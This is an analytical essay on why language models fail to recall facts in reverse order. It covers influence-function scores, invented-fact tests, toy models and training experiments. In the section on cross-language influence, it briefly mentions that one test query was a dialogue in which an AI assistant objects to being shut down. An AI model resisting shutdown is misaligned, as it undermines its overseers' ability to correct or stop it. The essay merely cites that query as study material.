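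*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) comes closest to what is needed, because the search tool released with it records the exact position of each term, so a user could work out which of two names came first. The paper leaves questions about the presentation of facts to future work, but speculates that presentation has minimal impact on the internal features it studied. That guess, which the paper did not test, fits poorly with order-specific learning.

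A useful study would count the passages that go from A to B and those that go from B to A for many facts. It would then test whether recall from A to B follows the first count more closely than the second, after allowing for how common each name is. If both counts mattered equally, that would be evidence against order-specific learning. Balancing the two orders in training seems to remove one-way recall. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports nearly identical accuracy in both directions after training on both.

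### Recall in newer models

Reverse questions are still harder for more recent models, but by a smaller margin. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They took the direction of each fact from its source article. If the article mentions Oasis before the club where the band played its first gig, asking for the club is a direct question and asking for the band is a reverse question. The models had very probably trained on these articles, but each is only one source for its fact, and the rest of the corpus may state the fact the other way round.

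Calderon and colleagues compared recall on direct and reverse questions only for facts that a model had "encoded", meaning that it could supply the second half of the fact when given the article's text up to that point. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones when it answered without reasoning first. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

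A 9-point gap is far smaller than GPT-4's in the celebrity test, but the two tests differ too much to show how far models have improved. Wikipedia facts are probably repeated more widely than the names of celebrities' parents, so a model is more likely to have seen them in both orders. Rarity also has a large effect of its own. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited fifth of pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth. The celebrity test combined rarity with reversal. Calderon and colleagues also kept only questions with a single right answer. Their comparison is still biased, because the test for encoding runs in the direct order and so selects facts that a model knows in that direction.

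The same study found no reverse disadvantage on multiple-choice questions. Nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold a two-way association but fail to retrieve it when the question runs against the order of the training text.

A multiple-choice question puts the right answer in the prompt, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If a model has learned only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk club, it can still take "Oasis" from a list of bands and check whether it leads to the club. Similarly, someone with a telephone directory sorted by name can match a number to its owner by looking up each name on a shortlist. *Distilling Directional Verification* offers some support for this reading. On its main set of facts, sentences running from child to parent gave better results whether the question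 asked for the parent or the child.

Reasoning before answering may help for the same reason, since a model can list candidates and test each one in the direction it knows. Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps models reach facts they already store. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Testing candidates would also produce this pattern, because it works only if the model has stored the fact in the direct order. GPT-5's 2-point gap after reasoning is therefore compatible with a one-way lookup.

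## Experiments with invented facts and flipped translations

Grosse and colleagues wrote their own training sequences about an invented country and an invented substance, so that their test of word order wouldn't depend on what the corpus contained. They could compute influence scores for these sequences without training the model on them, because an influence score depends on a training sequence only through its gradient.

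One query paired the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the completion "Zorald Pfaff". The other paired "Gleem is composed of" with "hydrogenium and oxium". They mirror the real queries about George Washington and the composition of water. Grosse and colleagues used fictional names to force the model to learn a new association, and they mention that the real equivalents gave similar patterns.

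### Six kinds of test sentence

For each query, Grosse and colleagues wrote six groups of sequences and compared their scores.

| Training sequence | Influence score |
|---|---|
| The fact in the query's order, in various wordings | Consistently high |
| The same, with the answer removed | Close to zero |
| A version with a changed meaning | Reduced |
| Irrelevant text | Close to zero |
| The fact with the answer first | Much lower, but above zero |
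| The answer-first version with the rest of the fact deleted | About the same as for the whole answer-first version |

In his 2023 talk, Grosse showed the Astrobia results for three model sizes and said that rewording a sentence hardly changed its score as long as the information stayed in the same order. A sentence can therefore score high without repeating the query word for word. This makes the effect of flipping more surprising, since "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" only reorders the query's words.

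Removing the name lowered the score to almost zero. Grosse took this as a sign that the relation was what mattered, which seems premature because the score measures only the probability of the name. Deleting the name would lower the score even if the model had learned only how to spell it. The sentences with a changed meaning are better evidence that the relation matters, because they presumably resembled the query about as closely as the rewordings did but still scored lower.

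### What remains after the flip

The answer-first sentences still scored above zero, but that score must come from the words of the answer rather than the relation, because it remains when the relation is deleted. Grosse and colleagues found that they could cut everything except "Zorald Pfaff" from the sentence about who led Astrobia without changing its score. The gleem sentences also scored about as high without the word "gleem" as with it.

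The deletion test is stronger than it may look. A next-token model can't see ahead, so it predicts a name at the start of a sequence in exactly the same way whether or not a description follows. The loss on the flipped sentence is the loss on the name plus the loss on the description given the name. Gradients add up in the same way, and so do influence scores:

$$\text{score}(\text{name, description}) = \text{score}(\text{name}) + \text{score}(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$$

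This equation follows from Grosse and colleagues' definition of the loss as a sum over tokens, though they don't write it out. The last term measures how much learning to predict the description after the name helps the model with the query. Deleting the description removes only that term. The score stayed about the same, so the term must be close to zero, which is what order-specific learning means.

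The sentences in the query's order split up similarly:

$$\text{score}(\text{description, name}) = \text{score}(\text{description}) + \text{score}(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$$

Removing the name here leaves only the score for the description, which was close to zero, so nearly all of the high score comes from predicting the name after the description.

A bare name probably helps because the score covers the whole completion, and "Zorald Pfaff" is an unlikely string that a model would have to build from several tokens. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the name has four tokens, and that training on it raises the log-probability of each of the last three by 0.01, given the tokens before it. The score is then 0.03, even though the model has not learned whose name it is and is no more likely to begin the name when asked about Astrobia.

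The paper's abstract describes influence as falling to near zero when the order of key phrases flips, while its results section says that the flipped sentences retain some influence. The results for the invented facts explain this difference, because the relation's contribution falls to near zero but the total score doesn't.

### Flipped translations

Grosse and colleagues also tested translation, using the English-to-Mandarin query about playing frisbee. They took highly influential sequences in which English text came before its Mandarin translation and put the Mandarin first, keeping the content the same. They report that this reduced the influence scores by at least an order of magnitude, and that random noise might explain the remaining influence in some cases. The pattern was similar across model sizes.

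In one example, adapted from the bilingual article about a singer's career, the article scored 0.116 for the 52-billion-parameter model with the English first, 0.030 with the Mandarin first, and 0.020 with the Mandarin alone. Adding one copy to the training data would therefore raise the probability of the frisbee translation by about 12%, 3% and 2%, respectively.

The score drops from 0.116 to 0.030, a factor of about 3.9, which is well short of an order of magnitude. But some of each score presumably comes from seeing any Mandarin text, just as some of the score for an Astrobia sentence comes from seeing the name. Subtracting the Mandarin-only score leaves 0.096 for the English-first version and 0.010 for the Mandarin-first version, a ratio of 9.6. Because the published scores have only three decimal places, the ratio could be anywhere from about 8.7 to 10.7. Grosse and colleagues don't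 make this subtraction, though they note that the Mandarin-first score is similar to the Mandarin-only one.

The subtraction is also less exact than it was for Astrobia because the article alternates between the languages. In the flipped version, each Mandarin passage comes before its English translation, but the next Mandarin passage then follows that English. The model could learn that Mandarin tends to follow English, which would help with the frisbee query even if it learned nothing about translating. Some of the remaining 0.010 may come from this, in which case the ratio understates the effect of order.

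The way the sequences were chosen, by contrast, could make the gap look larger than it is. Grosse and colleagues searched millions of candidates and chose these sequences because they scored highly in their original order. Any list of top scorers will include some whose scores are too high because of approximation error, and changing the text would probably remove part of that error. The invented facts don't have this problem, since the researchers wrote those sentences instead of picking them from a ranking.

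### Influence that crosses languages

The largest model probably does more than match strings of words, because the same study found that its influence scores carried over from one language to another. The flipped sentences alone could suggest that these models only match strings.

Grosse and colleagues started with two English queries, the question about what water is made of and a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For each query and model size, they took the ten most influential English sequences and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. In the 810-million-parameter model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with model size, and Grosse said in his talk that at 52 billion parameters it was "just as strong" as on the original English queries.

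That result is impressive because choosing the sequences for their influence on the English queries should have given English an advantage. For the largest model, replacing all the words seems to have mattered less than swapping two phrases, even though a flipped sentence can contain every word of the query and Korean doesn't share an alphabet with English.

The two findings are compatible because translating a query doesn't reverse its order. The Korean prompt about water still comes before the Korean completion about hydrogen and oxygen, and the most influential English passage for the water query also mentions water first, so the order was the same in both languages. Increasing model size from 810 million to 52 billion parameters raised cross-language influence from almost nothing to roughly the level of same-language influence, but larger models still showed the word-order effect, which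 Grosse and colleagues attribute to the split between lower and upper layers.

However, the evidence for parity between languages is thin. It comes from two queries, only one of which is about a fact. The word-order and cross-language tests also used different examples, some invented and some real. Nobody scored the Astrobia sentences against a Korean Astrobia query, which would have allowed a direct comparison between changing the language and changing the order.

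### What invented facts rule out

The corpus presumably never mentions who led Astrobia, so it can't contain one order of that fact more often than the other. This removes the base-rate problem that affects searches of real text. Unlike the celebrity test, the Astrobia test also keeps the cue the same and changes only the training sentence.

Using invented facts doesn't remove what the model has already learned about phrasing. The scores depend on the model's weights, which come from ordinary pretraining. A model that has read thousands of sentences like "The first President of Kenya was Jomo Kenyatta" may have become good at learning a new name in that position. If the corpus usually presents such facts with the office first, that could be why learning is order-specific, even for a country the model has never read about.

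This amounts to a second version of the corpus-direction explanation. The original version, which concerns how often the text states a particular fact in each order, can't explain the gap in the Astrobia scores. The Astrobia test doesn't rule out the second version, which concerns how the text states facts of that kind.

The second version is open to doubt, though. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" is an ordinary English sentence, and arguably more natural than the one that ends with the name. If familiar phrasing made facts easier to learn, it should have helped this flipped sentence at least as much. The gleem test is less useful here because English speakers normally name a substance before its ingredients, so the flipped version may have been both reversed and unusual.

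Berglund and colleagues describe how people often state a fact in both orders. Learning this pattern could also have helped models transfer facts from one order to the other. The Astrobia models had plenty of chances to learn it in pretraining, but the score for the relation in the flipped sentence was still close to zero.

A remaining worry is that models may treat made-up facts differently from real ones. Berglund and colleagues raise this possibility about their own dataset, which GPT-4 wrote. A name like Zorald Pfaff could well make a sentence look like fiction. Grosse and colleagues say that real equivalents gave similar patterns, which is some reassurance, but they provide a detailed comparison only for the invented facts.

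Testing the second version properly would require control over pretraining. One could train a model from scratch on text that states every kind of fact equally often in both orders, then measure the influence of new facts. If flipped sentences still had no effect beyond that of the name alone, habits of phrasing couldn't be the cause.

### Each invented fact has only one query

The study never queries the same invented fact in both directions. Its Astrobia query runs from the description to the name, with no matching query that starts with "Zorald Pfaff was" and measures the probability of the description. For translation, Grosse and colleagues also list a Mandarin-to-English query for the same frisbee paragraph, but their word-order results are for the English-to-Mandarin query.

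The missing direction matters because, if learning is order-specific, reversing the query should swap the scores. The sentence that starts with Zorald Pfaff should score low when the answer to the query is his name and high when the answer is his office. Without the second query, a low score on the first could also mean that the sentence is poor training material for any question about Astrobia.

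The gleem results answer part of this objection. The high-scoring sentences in the Astrobia test begin with a description and end with a name, while those in the gleem test begin with the name of a substance and end with what it is made of. A general advantage for sentences that start with names, or for those that start with descriptions, can't explain both results. But in both tests the answer comes late in the high-scoring sentences, so the results would also fit a model that learns more from whatever comes last. A reverse query would test this, and it could reuse sentences the researchers had already written. In their fine-tuning experiments, Berglund and colleagues taught models invented facts in both orders, and recall failed in reverse either way.

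### How reliable the scores are for invented facts

More recent work uses invented facts to test attribution methods themselves. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on facts it couldn't have seen before. In one task, documents taught the model that a new function always returns a certain value. Yu and colleagues added the function names to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. This is a stricter control than using a name like Zorald Pfaff, which is made up of tokens the model already knows.

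Only the fine-tuning documents could have taught the model these facts, so an accurate method should rank those documents at the top. When each fact had one document, EK-FAC ranked it first about 70% of the time. When each fact had 50 documents, only about 45% of them appeared in the top 50. Adding documents that matched the query's format but described a different function made the results worse.

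Yu and colleagues attribute many of these errors to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. A token's gradient scales with $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A model that has learned a fact well may therefore produce almost no gradient at the word that states it, and the gradients from the many other words in the document outweigh it. When Yu and colleagues removed the $1-p$ factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, EK-FAC found nearly all the right documents in the function task.

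This problem probably had little effect on the Astrobia scores. The models had never seen the fact, so they can hardly have been confident that "Zorald" would follow the description. They also wouldn't have been confident about "Astrobia" in the flipped sentence, since many other countries could follow "the first President of the Republic of". A vanishing gradient therefore doesn't seem to explain the near-zero contribution from the description. Comparing two versions of one short sentence is also easier than picking the right documents out of a large pool, where any irrelevant document could get a high score by chance. The bilingual article is more prone to this sort of noise because it is much longer.

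Yu and colleagues also provide some evidence that high EK-FAC scores identify text that matters in real training. Using facts from Akyürek and colleagues' FTRACE benchmark, they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by up to 30% with the standard EK-FAC scores, compared with 7% for plain gradient products. This supports the high scores for same-order text more than the low scores for flipped text, since the test removed only highly ranked documents.

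The word-order experiments cover only two invented facts and one translation query. Berglund and colleagues consider the study's reliance on approximations a limitation, although they find its justification for them convincing. They also point out that all of its results come from private models, so outside researchers can't rerun the Astrobia sentences on the same weights. Outside researchers could run an equivalent test on an open model, and Yu and colleagues have released their code, datasets and fine-tuned models. Their benchmark varies the number of documents per fact, the number of facts and the presence of lookalike documents. Varying word order as well, with queries in both directions, would supply the missing half of the Astrobia experiment for many facts at once.

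## Theory: why next-token training favours one order

Flipped sentences had low influence scores in models with up to 52 billion weights. A model with sixteen weights shows the same pattern, and its scores can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic. A training sequence gets a high score when it makes the model predict similar tokens in similar contexts. Reversing a sentence changes which words are context and which words the model predicts, so the contexts and predicted tokens no longer match.

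### Similar contexts and similar errors

A layer's gradient is a sum over token positions, and each position contributes the product of its activations and its error signal. The activations encode the text up to that position, and the error signal indicates how the layer's output should change to improve the predictions that depend on it. The gradient for a query has the same form.

Suppose that K-FAC, the simpler version of EK-FAC, approximates the curvature and that there is no damping. The score for one layer is then

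$$\text{score}=\sum_{u}\sum_{t}\big(a_u^{\top}A^{-1}a_t\big)\,\big(\delta_u^{\top}S^{-1}\delta_t\big)$$

where $u$ runs over positions in the query and $t$ over positions in the training sequence. The vectors $a$ are activations and the vectors $\delta$ are error signals. $A$ and $S$ are the two small matrices that K-FAC fits to the layer's inputs and errors, and their inverses give less weight to features that turn up in nearly all text.

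Each pair of positions contributes the similarity of its contexts multiplied by the similarity of its errors, so a pair contributes nothing if either similarity is zero. The formula follows from equations in the influence study, though Grosse and colleagues don't write it out. The same formula without the two matrices is a known shortcut for comparing gradients. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls this shortcut the "ghost dot-product", and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) calls the context similarity "activation correlation".

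The score for the whole model is the sum of its layers' scores. The published scores also used damping and the eigenvalue correction, so their terms don't split exactly into two factors, but they are still built from the same overlaps between activations and between errors.

In the Astrobia query, the model must predict "Zorald" after "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". A same-order sentence has a position where the model must predict the same name after much the same words, so both factors are high. In the flipped sentence, "Zorald" comes before any mention of Astrobia, so the errors match at that position but the contexts don't. The contexts match after the description, but the next token there is a full stop instead of the name, so the errors differ.

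So in a flipped sentence, the two factors are never both high for a pair of positions that links the two halves of the fact. They can still both be high for pairs within the name, such as "Pfaff" after "Zorald", which is why the name alone kept some influence.

### A model with four symbols

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four symbols, A, B, C and D, and predicts the next symbol from the current one. Each symbol has an input vector of length 1. A four-by-four weight matrix turns this vector into four numbers called logits, one per possible next symbol, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. All sixteen weights are zero, so the model gives every symbol a probability of 0.25.

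The query is B after A. The curvature matrices are identities, so both similarities are dot products. The error vector is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, so for a target of B it is (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25). Its dot product with itself is 0.75. Its dot product with the error vector for a target of A, (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), is −0.25. This is negative because making one symbol more likely makes the others less likely.

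C stands for the text before the fact, such as the end of the previous sentence. Suppose the input vectors for A and B are orthogonal (their dot product is 0), and those for A and C have a dot product of 0.2.

| Training text | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.75 × 1 | 0.75 |
| B, A | −0.25 × 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | (−0.25 × 0.2) + (0.75 × 1) | 0.70 |
| C, A | −0.25 × 0.2 | −0.05 |
| C, B, A | (0.75 × 0.2) + (−0.25 × 0) | 0.15 |
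| C, B | 0.75 × 0.2 | 0.15 |

The last four rows show the same pattern as the invented facts. Deleting A from the flipped version leaves the 0.15 unchanged, because it comes entirely from predicting B after C.

The result doesn't depend much on the inputs being orthogonal. If A and B overlapped by 0.2, the text "B, A" would score −0.05, so training on it would do slight harm. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and uniform predictions, the −0.25 would shrink to −0.00002, and even a large overlap would hardly matter.

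In a real deep network, unlike in this toy model, the error signal at a layer has passed back through all the layers above, so it isn't simply the gap between predicted and actual tokens. Two different target words could in principle produce similar error signals at a middle layer, and the toy model can't show whether they do.

### Training raises one weight and leaves its mirror image alone

The toy model describes a single training step, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that, in two simple models, the same asymmetry lasts through a whole training run.

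The simpler of these is close to the toy model. It has a matrix $\Theta$, and if every token has its own separate input, the entry $\Theta_{ij}$ is the logit for token $j$ after token $i$. Training on the pair $(i,j)$ can raise $\Theta_{ij}$ but not $\Theta_{ji}$, and only $\Theta_{ji}$ matters for the reverse question.

The training data gave the model every chance to notice that facts are reversible. All pairs but one appeared in both orders, and the test was on the missing half of the remaining pair. For vectors with enough dimensions, the proof guarantees that

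$$\frac{\text{reverse loss now}}{\text{reverse loss at the start}} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{\text{training loss now}}{\text{training loss at the start}}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

with high probability, for any chosen $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of what it was.

The other model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows are tokens for a relation and its inverse. Its weights start at zero, so each of the $M$ vocabulary tokens starts with probability $1/M$. Zhu and colleagues proved that the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for training sentences and never rises above $1/M$ for their unseen reversals.

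Next-token training favours one order because the model's prediction depends only on the first token's row in a weight matrix. If B has only ever come last, training has never updated B's row, so the model's prediction when B comes first is no better than chance.

This theorem shows a less serious limitation than it seems to. In the model that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the last token of the prompt, which is the arrow, can't attend to itself. The model therefore makes the same prediction for "B →" as for "B ←". Because its predictions don't depend on the relation, it can't learn that one relation reverses another, however many examples it is trained on.

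Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer, which doesn't have this handicap. Its training data contained 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but did no better than a uniform guess on the missing reversals. The logits from the first token to the last were large for every order in the training data and close to zero for the orders left out.

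### Reading in lower layers, predicting in upper layers

A deep model might avoid the toy model's one-way recall if it used the same weights to read a name and to predict it. Grosse and colleagues suggest a reason why it doesn't. A transformer processes the words it has read from the bottom layer upwards, building more abstract representations as it goes, but it must determine the details of the next word in its top layers.

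When a model is asked who the first US President was, its lower layers represent the description and its upper layers produce the name. When it trains on the sentence "George Washington was the first President of the United States", the lower layers represent Washington and the upper layers produce the description. Different layers have different weights, so a training step that improves how the lower layers represent Washington does not directly help the upper layers produce his name.

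Berglund and colleagues sketched a different reason. They suggest that training on "A is B" may slightly change the model's representation of A so that it includes information about B. It would make sense for the same update to add information about A to the representation of B. But they call the update "myopic" because the gradient depends only on how well the model predicts B from A, not on whether it will ever have to predict A from B.

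The myopic gradient is only part of the explanation. Each step is computed from one direction, so nothing in the loss pushes the model to learn the reverse. But if the same weights served both directions, a step that improved one would also improve the other. The model fails to learn the reverse because the two directions also depend on separate weights.

The split between lower and upper layers may not be essential, though, because the toy model has only one layer and still shows the full drop. It instead separates reading from predicting within its weight matrix, where each column belongs to an input and each row to an output.

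Translation also fits the layer account poorly. Most of the influence on the English-to-Mandarin query came from the middle layers, where one might expect a model to represent meaning the same way whether it is reading or writing. Yet flipping the order of the languages still cut the scores sharply. The two-factor score can explain this without the split, because a flipped translation makes the model predict English after Mandarin, while the query makes it predict Mandarin after English.

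Other results from the same study hint at what the layers do. When Grosse and colleagues searched using only the lower or only the upper third of the layers, the top passages for a query about measuring inflation shared words with its completion, "the Consumer Price Index". The top passage for the middle third discussed several economic indicators without naming that index. The lower layers could produce a match with the completion even if they dealt only with context, because the model takes "Consumer" as input before it predicts "Price", so a completion of several tokens is partly context too.

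### When reversed text would help

In the toy model, flipped text can influence the query without any change to the loss. This happens if A and B have separate input vectors that don't overlap with any others, and the weight matrix is forced to be symmetric, so that the weight from A to B and the weight from B to A are the same number. The text "A, B" still scores 0.75 for the query, but "B, A" now scores 0.5625 instead of 0, because training on it raises the shared weight.

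Zhu and colleagues consider this kind of remedy but doubt that it is practical, because a developer would have to find the right constraint for each of countless pairs of relations. They also consider changing the loss to treat both directions alike, but training on "John is tall" might then teach the model to write "tall is John". A model that reversed everything would be a bad one because most word order in a language is not reversible.

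Sharing the table of token vectors between input and output is a weaker constraint. Zhu and colleagues' theory covers this case, since their transformer uses the same embeddings on both sides. They say that sharing may relate the weights from A to B to those from B to A, but only weakly. Training a model to fill in masked words changes the prediction task. For a one-layer model trained this way, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* derives a similar product of two factors and proves that it is positive, because the model then predicts the same word from the same cue in both orders.

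Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that transformers could learn to reverse facts without giving up next-token prediction. They trained ordinary GPT-2-style models to predict the last item of a fact. Each entity had its own vector instead of a name spelled out in tokens, and the facts used six pairs of inverse relations. The training data included one set of entities with all its facts in both orders, and a separate set with each fact in only one order.

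The models then had to supply the missing orders for the second set. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. Models with one layer did about as well as models with 18 layers. Wang and Sun report the best result from any point in training, which slightly overstates the models' performance, but random guessing among thousands of entities would score close to zero.

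This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer experiment, which had the same basic design. The clearest difference is scale. Wang and Sun used between 2,500 and 100,000 entities to teach the pattern and trained for 3 million steps, while Zhu and colleagues had 140 pairs. Perhaps a model needs many examples before a general rule for reversing facts is easier to learn than many separate facts.

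The loss alone doesn't force models to learn facts one way. Wang and Sun attribute one-way learning to how real models handle names. A model's lower layers recognise a name it has read, and its upper layers form the name it will predict. They suspect that the model fails to treat the two as the same entity. Grosse and colleagues give a similar account.

Wang and Sun describe another problem, which they call entanglement. A training step meant for one entity also affects other entities, in proportion to how much their activations overlap. In their derivation, this overlap is a dot product of activations, like the context factor in an influence score. Training on facts about one person will therefore interfere with facts about another person with a similar name, which makes a rule for reversal harder to learn.

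### The Identity Bridge

Training on some sentences that add no facts can also enable a model to reverse the facts it learns. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements of the form "A is A" to the training data, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

The theory covers a one-layer transformer that pays equal attention to an entity and a relation. The vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", so the model's inputs already indicate that the two relations are inverses. The main weight matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, and gradient descent trains both. As training continues, this setup favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A small nuclear norm tends to mean that a few patterns account for most of the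 matrix's entries.

Ma and colleagues proved that if the data contains only forward facts, the right answer to a reverse question gets the same logit as every other candidate of its kind, even with the hint about inverse relations. If the data also contains identity statements, the right answer gets a higher logit than every alternative. Both results assume that the optimisation problem has a single solution.

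A simplified example with one couple shows where the difference comes from. The matrix has four entries, which measure how strongly reading "Alice" or "Bob" supports producing either name. Suppose that training on the forward fact fixes the Alice-to-Bob entry at 1. The nuclear norm is then smallest when all the other entries are 0, including Bob-to-Alice. Now suppose that identity statements also fix the Alice-to-Alice and Bob-to-Bob entries at 1. The norm is about 2.24 if the Bob-to-Alice entry stays at 0, but falls to 2 if that entry is 1, because the matrix's two rows are then identical. Minimising the norm therefore makes the model fill in the reverse fact.

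In a real language model, this method worked only after Ma and colleagues reworded the identity statements. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 100 randomly matched couples. With plain statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts, and it often answered "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. They then replaced each statement with a question that asked for the wife of Alice's husband and had the answer "Alice", and they repeated each forward fact six times. After these changes, the model answered about half of the reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. A parent-and-child version gave similar results.

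The remaining failures suggest that the effect is fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers but about 10% when they were three tokens long. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training.

The two-factor score may explain why the rewording mattered. The reworded question and the test question about Bob's wife have the same answer, so their errors match. Their contexts also match if the model represents "Alice's husband" and "Bob" similarly, which the other training sentences encourage by giving both phrases the answer "Bob". The plain identity statement has the right answer, but its context contains the wrong relation.

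Ma and colleagues' recipe trains the model to produce "Alice" after a description of Bob, which is most of what training on a reversed sentence would do. Their claim to have broken the reversal curse without training on reversed data is true only in the sense that "Bob" never comes before "Alice".

The recipe also shows how influence scores can miss a fact's contribution. In a simplified version with two weight matrices and no relation vectors, a small gradient step on the forward fact makes the internal vectors for the two names more alike but doesn't raise the probability of "Alice" after "Bob". Because the vectors are more alike, a later step on "Alice is Alice" raises the probability of "Alice" after either name. A score based on single steps would attribute the increase after "Bob" almost entirely to the identity statement, even though only the forward fact links Alice to Bob. Grosse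 and colleagues' warning that influence functions might miss some learning across word orders is therefore realistic.

### What the drop reveals about stored facts

The toy model's scores drop for flipped text even though its weights are all zero and it has stored no facts. The drop comes from combining a one-way prediction task with separate weights for reading and predicting, and both are in place before the model learns anything. Low scores for flipped text are therefore not good evidence of how a model stores facts.

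The drop is weak evidence for one-way recall, because it would probably have appeared whether the model used a one-way lookup or a shared record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone considers the two equally likely, and that the chance of seeing the drop is 99% under a one-way lookup and 90% under a shared record. Seeing it should then raise their confidence in a one-way lookup from 50% to about 52%.

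The experiment was worth running because the opposite result was possible and would have been much more informative. If "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had scored nearly as high as its reversal, no simple version of the theory could have explained it. That result would have been strong evidence that a large model had learned to link the two directions, as Wang and Sun's models seem to have done.

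If the influence scores are roughly right, the drop means that pretraining had not given these models' MLP layers a representation in which learning a new fact in one order immediately makes it available in the other. The theory didn't guarantee this result, since Wang and Sun's models learned to reverse facts.

But this finding is about how a model learns new facts, and it doesn't show how the model stores facts it has already learned. Similarly, watching a clerk add an entry to a telephone directory sorted by name doesn't show whether somebody has already compiled a second directory, sorted by number, from the older entries. A model trained on a fact thousands of times in both orders may have two separate entries for it or one shared record, and the score of one more flipped sentence is weak evidence of which.

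Models that can reverse facts would be a useful test of influence functions, but neither Wang and Sun nor Ma and colleagues computed influence scores for theirs. If flipped facts scored well in Wang and Sun's models, the near-zero scores in large language models would be more convincing evidence that no transfer occurs. Near-zero scores in Wang and Sun's models would instead mean that the method misses real transfer.

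## Training experiments: does a fact taught in one order transfer to the other?

The near-zero scores for flipped sentences imply that training a model on a fact in one order should not improve its recall in the other. Researchers have tested this by teaching models invented facts. With ordinary next-token training, reverse recall has nearly always stayed at or near zero. It improves, often greatly, when training also makes the model predict the first half of a fact from the second.

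### Fine-tuning on invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They divided the facts into three sets of 30. One set always put the name first and another always put the description first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that models had a chance to notice that facts can appear either way round. With 30 paraphrases per fact and order, this made 3,600 short documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on them and then tested the first two sets with new wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

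| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model with zero accuracy could still have learned something, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probability of the correct name after the description with that of a random name for each name-first fact. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 fine-tuned models (four sizes, three runs each).

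With only 30 facts, this test could have missed a small effect. The published p-values suggest that a typical run could have missed a rise of 1 to 1.5 units, and a rise of 1 unit would nearly triple the name's probability. But the correct name was, on average, less likely than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs, so there is no sign of a missed rise. Those runs are not independent, because they shared the same facts. The random names also came from the fine-tuning data, and the model may have learned to produce some of them after a description, which would have made the correct name look worse.

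Reverse recall stayed near zero when Berglund and colleagues tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on their smallest GPT-3 model, and when they used a larger dataset of 40,000 documents. When the prompt contained the fact, however, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it at least 96% of the time.

A second experiment used instructions instead of facts. Some Llama-1 models were trained on instructions that put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and others on instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). For 1,000 of the 1,100 question-answer pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, which showed the models how to follow the instructions. On the other 100 pairs, models trained on question-first instructions answered more than 80% correctly, and models trained on answer-first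 instructions answered less than 7% correctly. Berglund and colleagues attribute the second group's correct answers to chance, because a model can sometimes guess an answer that suits the question.

The celebrity test included only 30 facts in both orders, which may be too few to teach a general pattern. In the instruction test, the models had 1,000 demonstrations and still didn't apply the pattern to the remaining pairs.

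### How fine-tuning differs from an influence score

Berglund and colleagues think their result confirms something close to the prediction from the influence study. Both methods start from trained weights and look at how those weights change to fit some extra text, but they differ greatly in other respects.

An influence score estimates the effect of one added copy in a huge corpus, whereas fine-tuning repeats each fact many times in a tiny one. Ten passes over the data, the number used in the GPT-3 settings search, would show the model each fact 300 times. If each showing had raised the log-probability of the reverse answer by 0.01, and the effects had added up, the total increase would have been 3, large enough to detect in most of the 12 runs. This is only a rough guide, because a fine-tuning step does not have the same size of effect as one added copy in pretraining.

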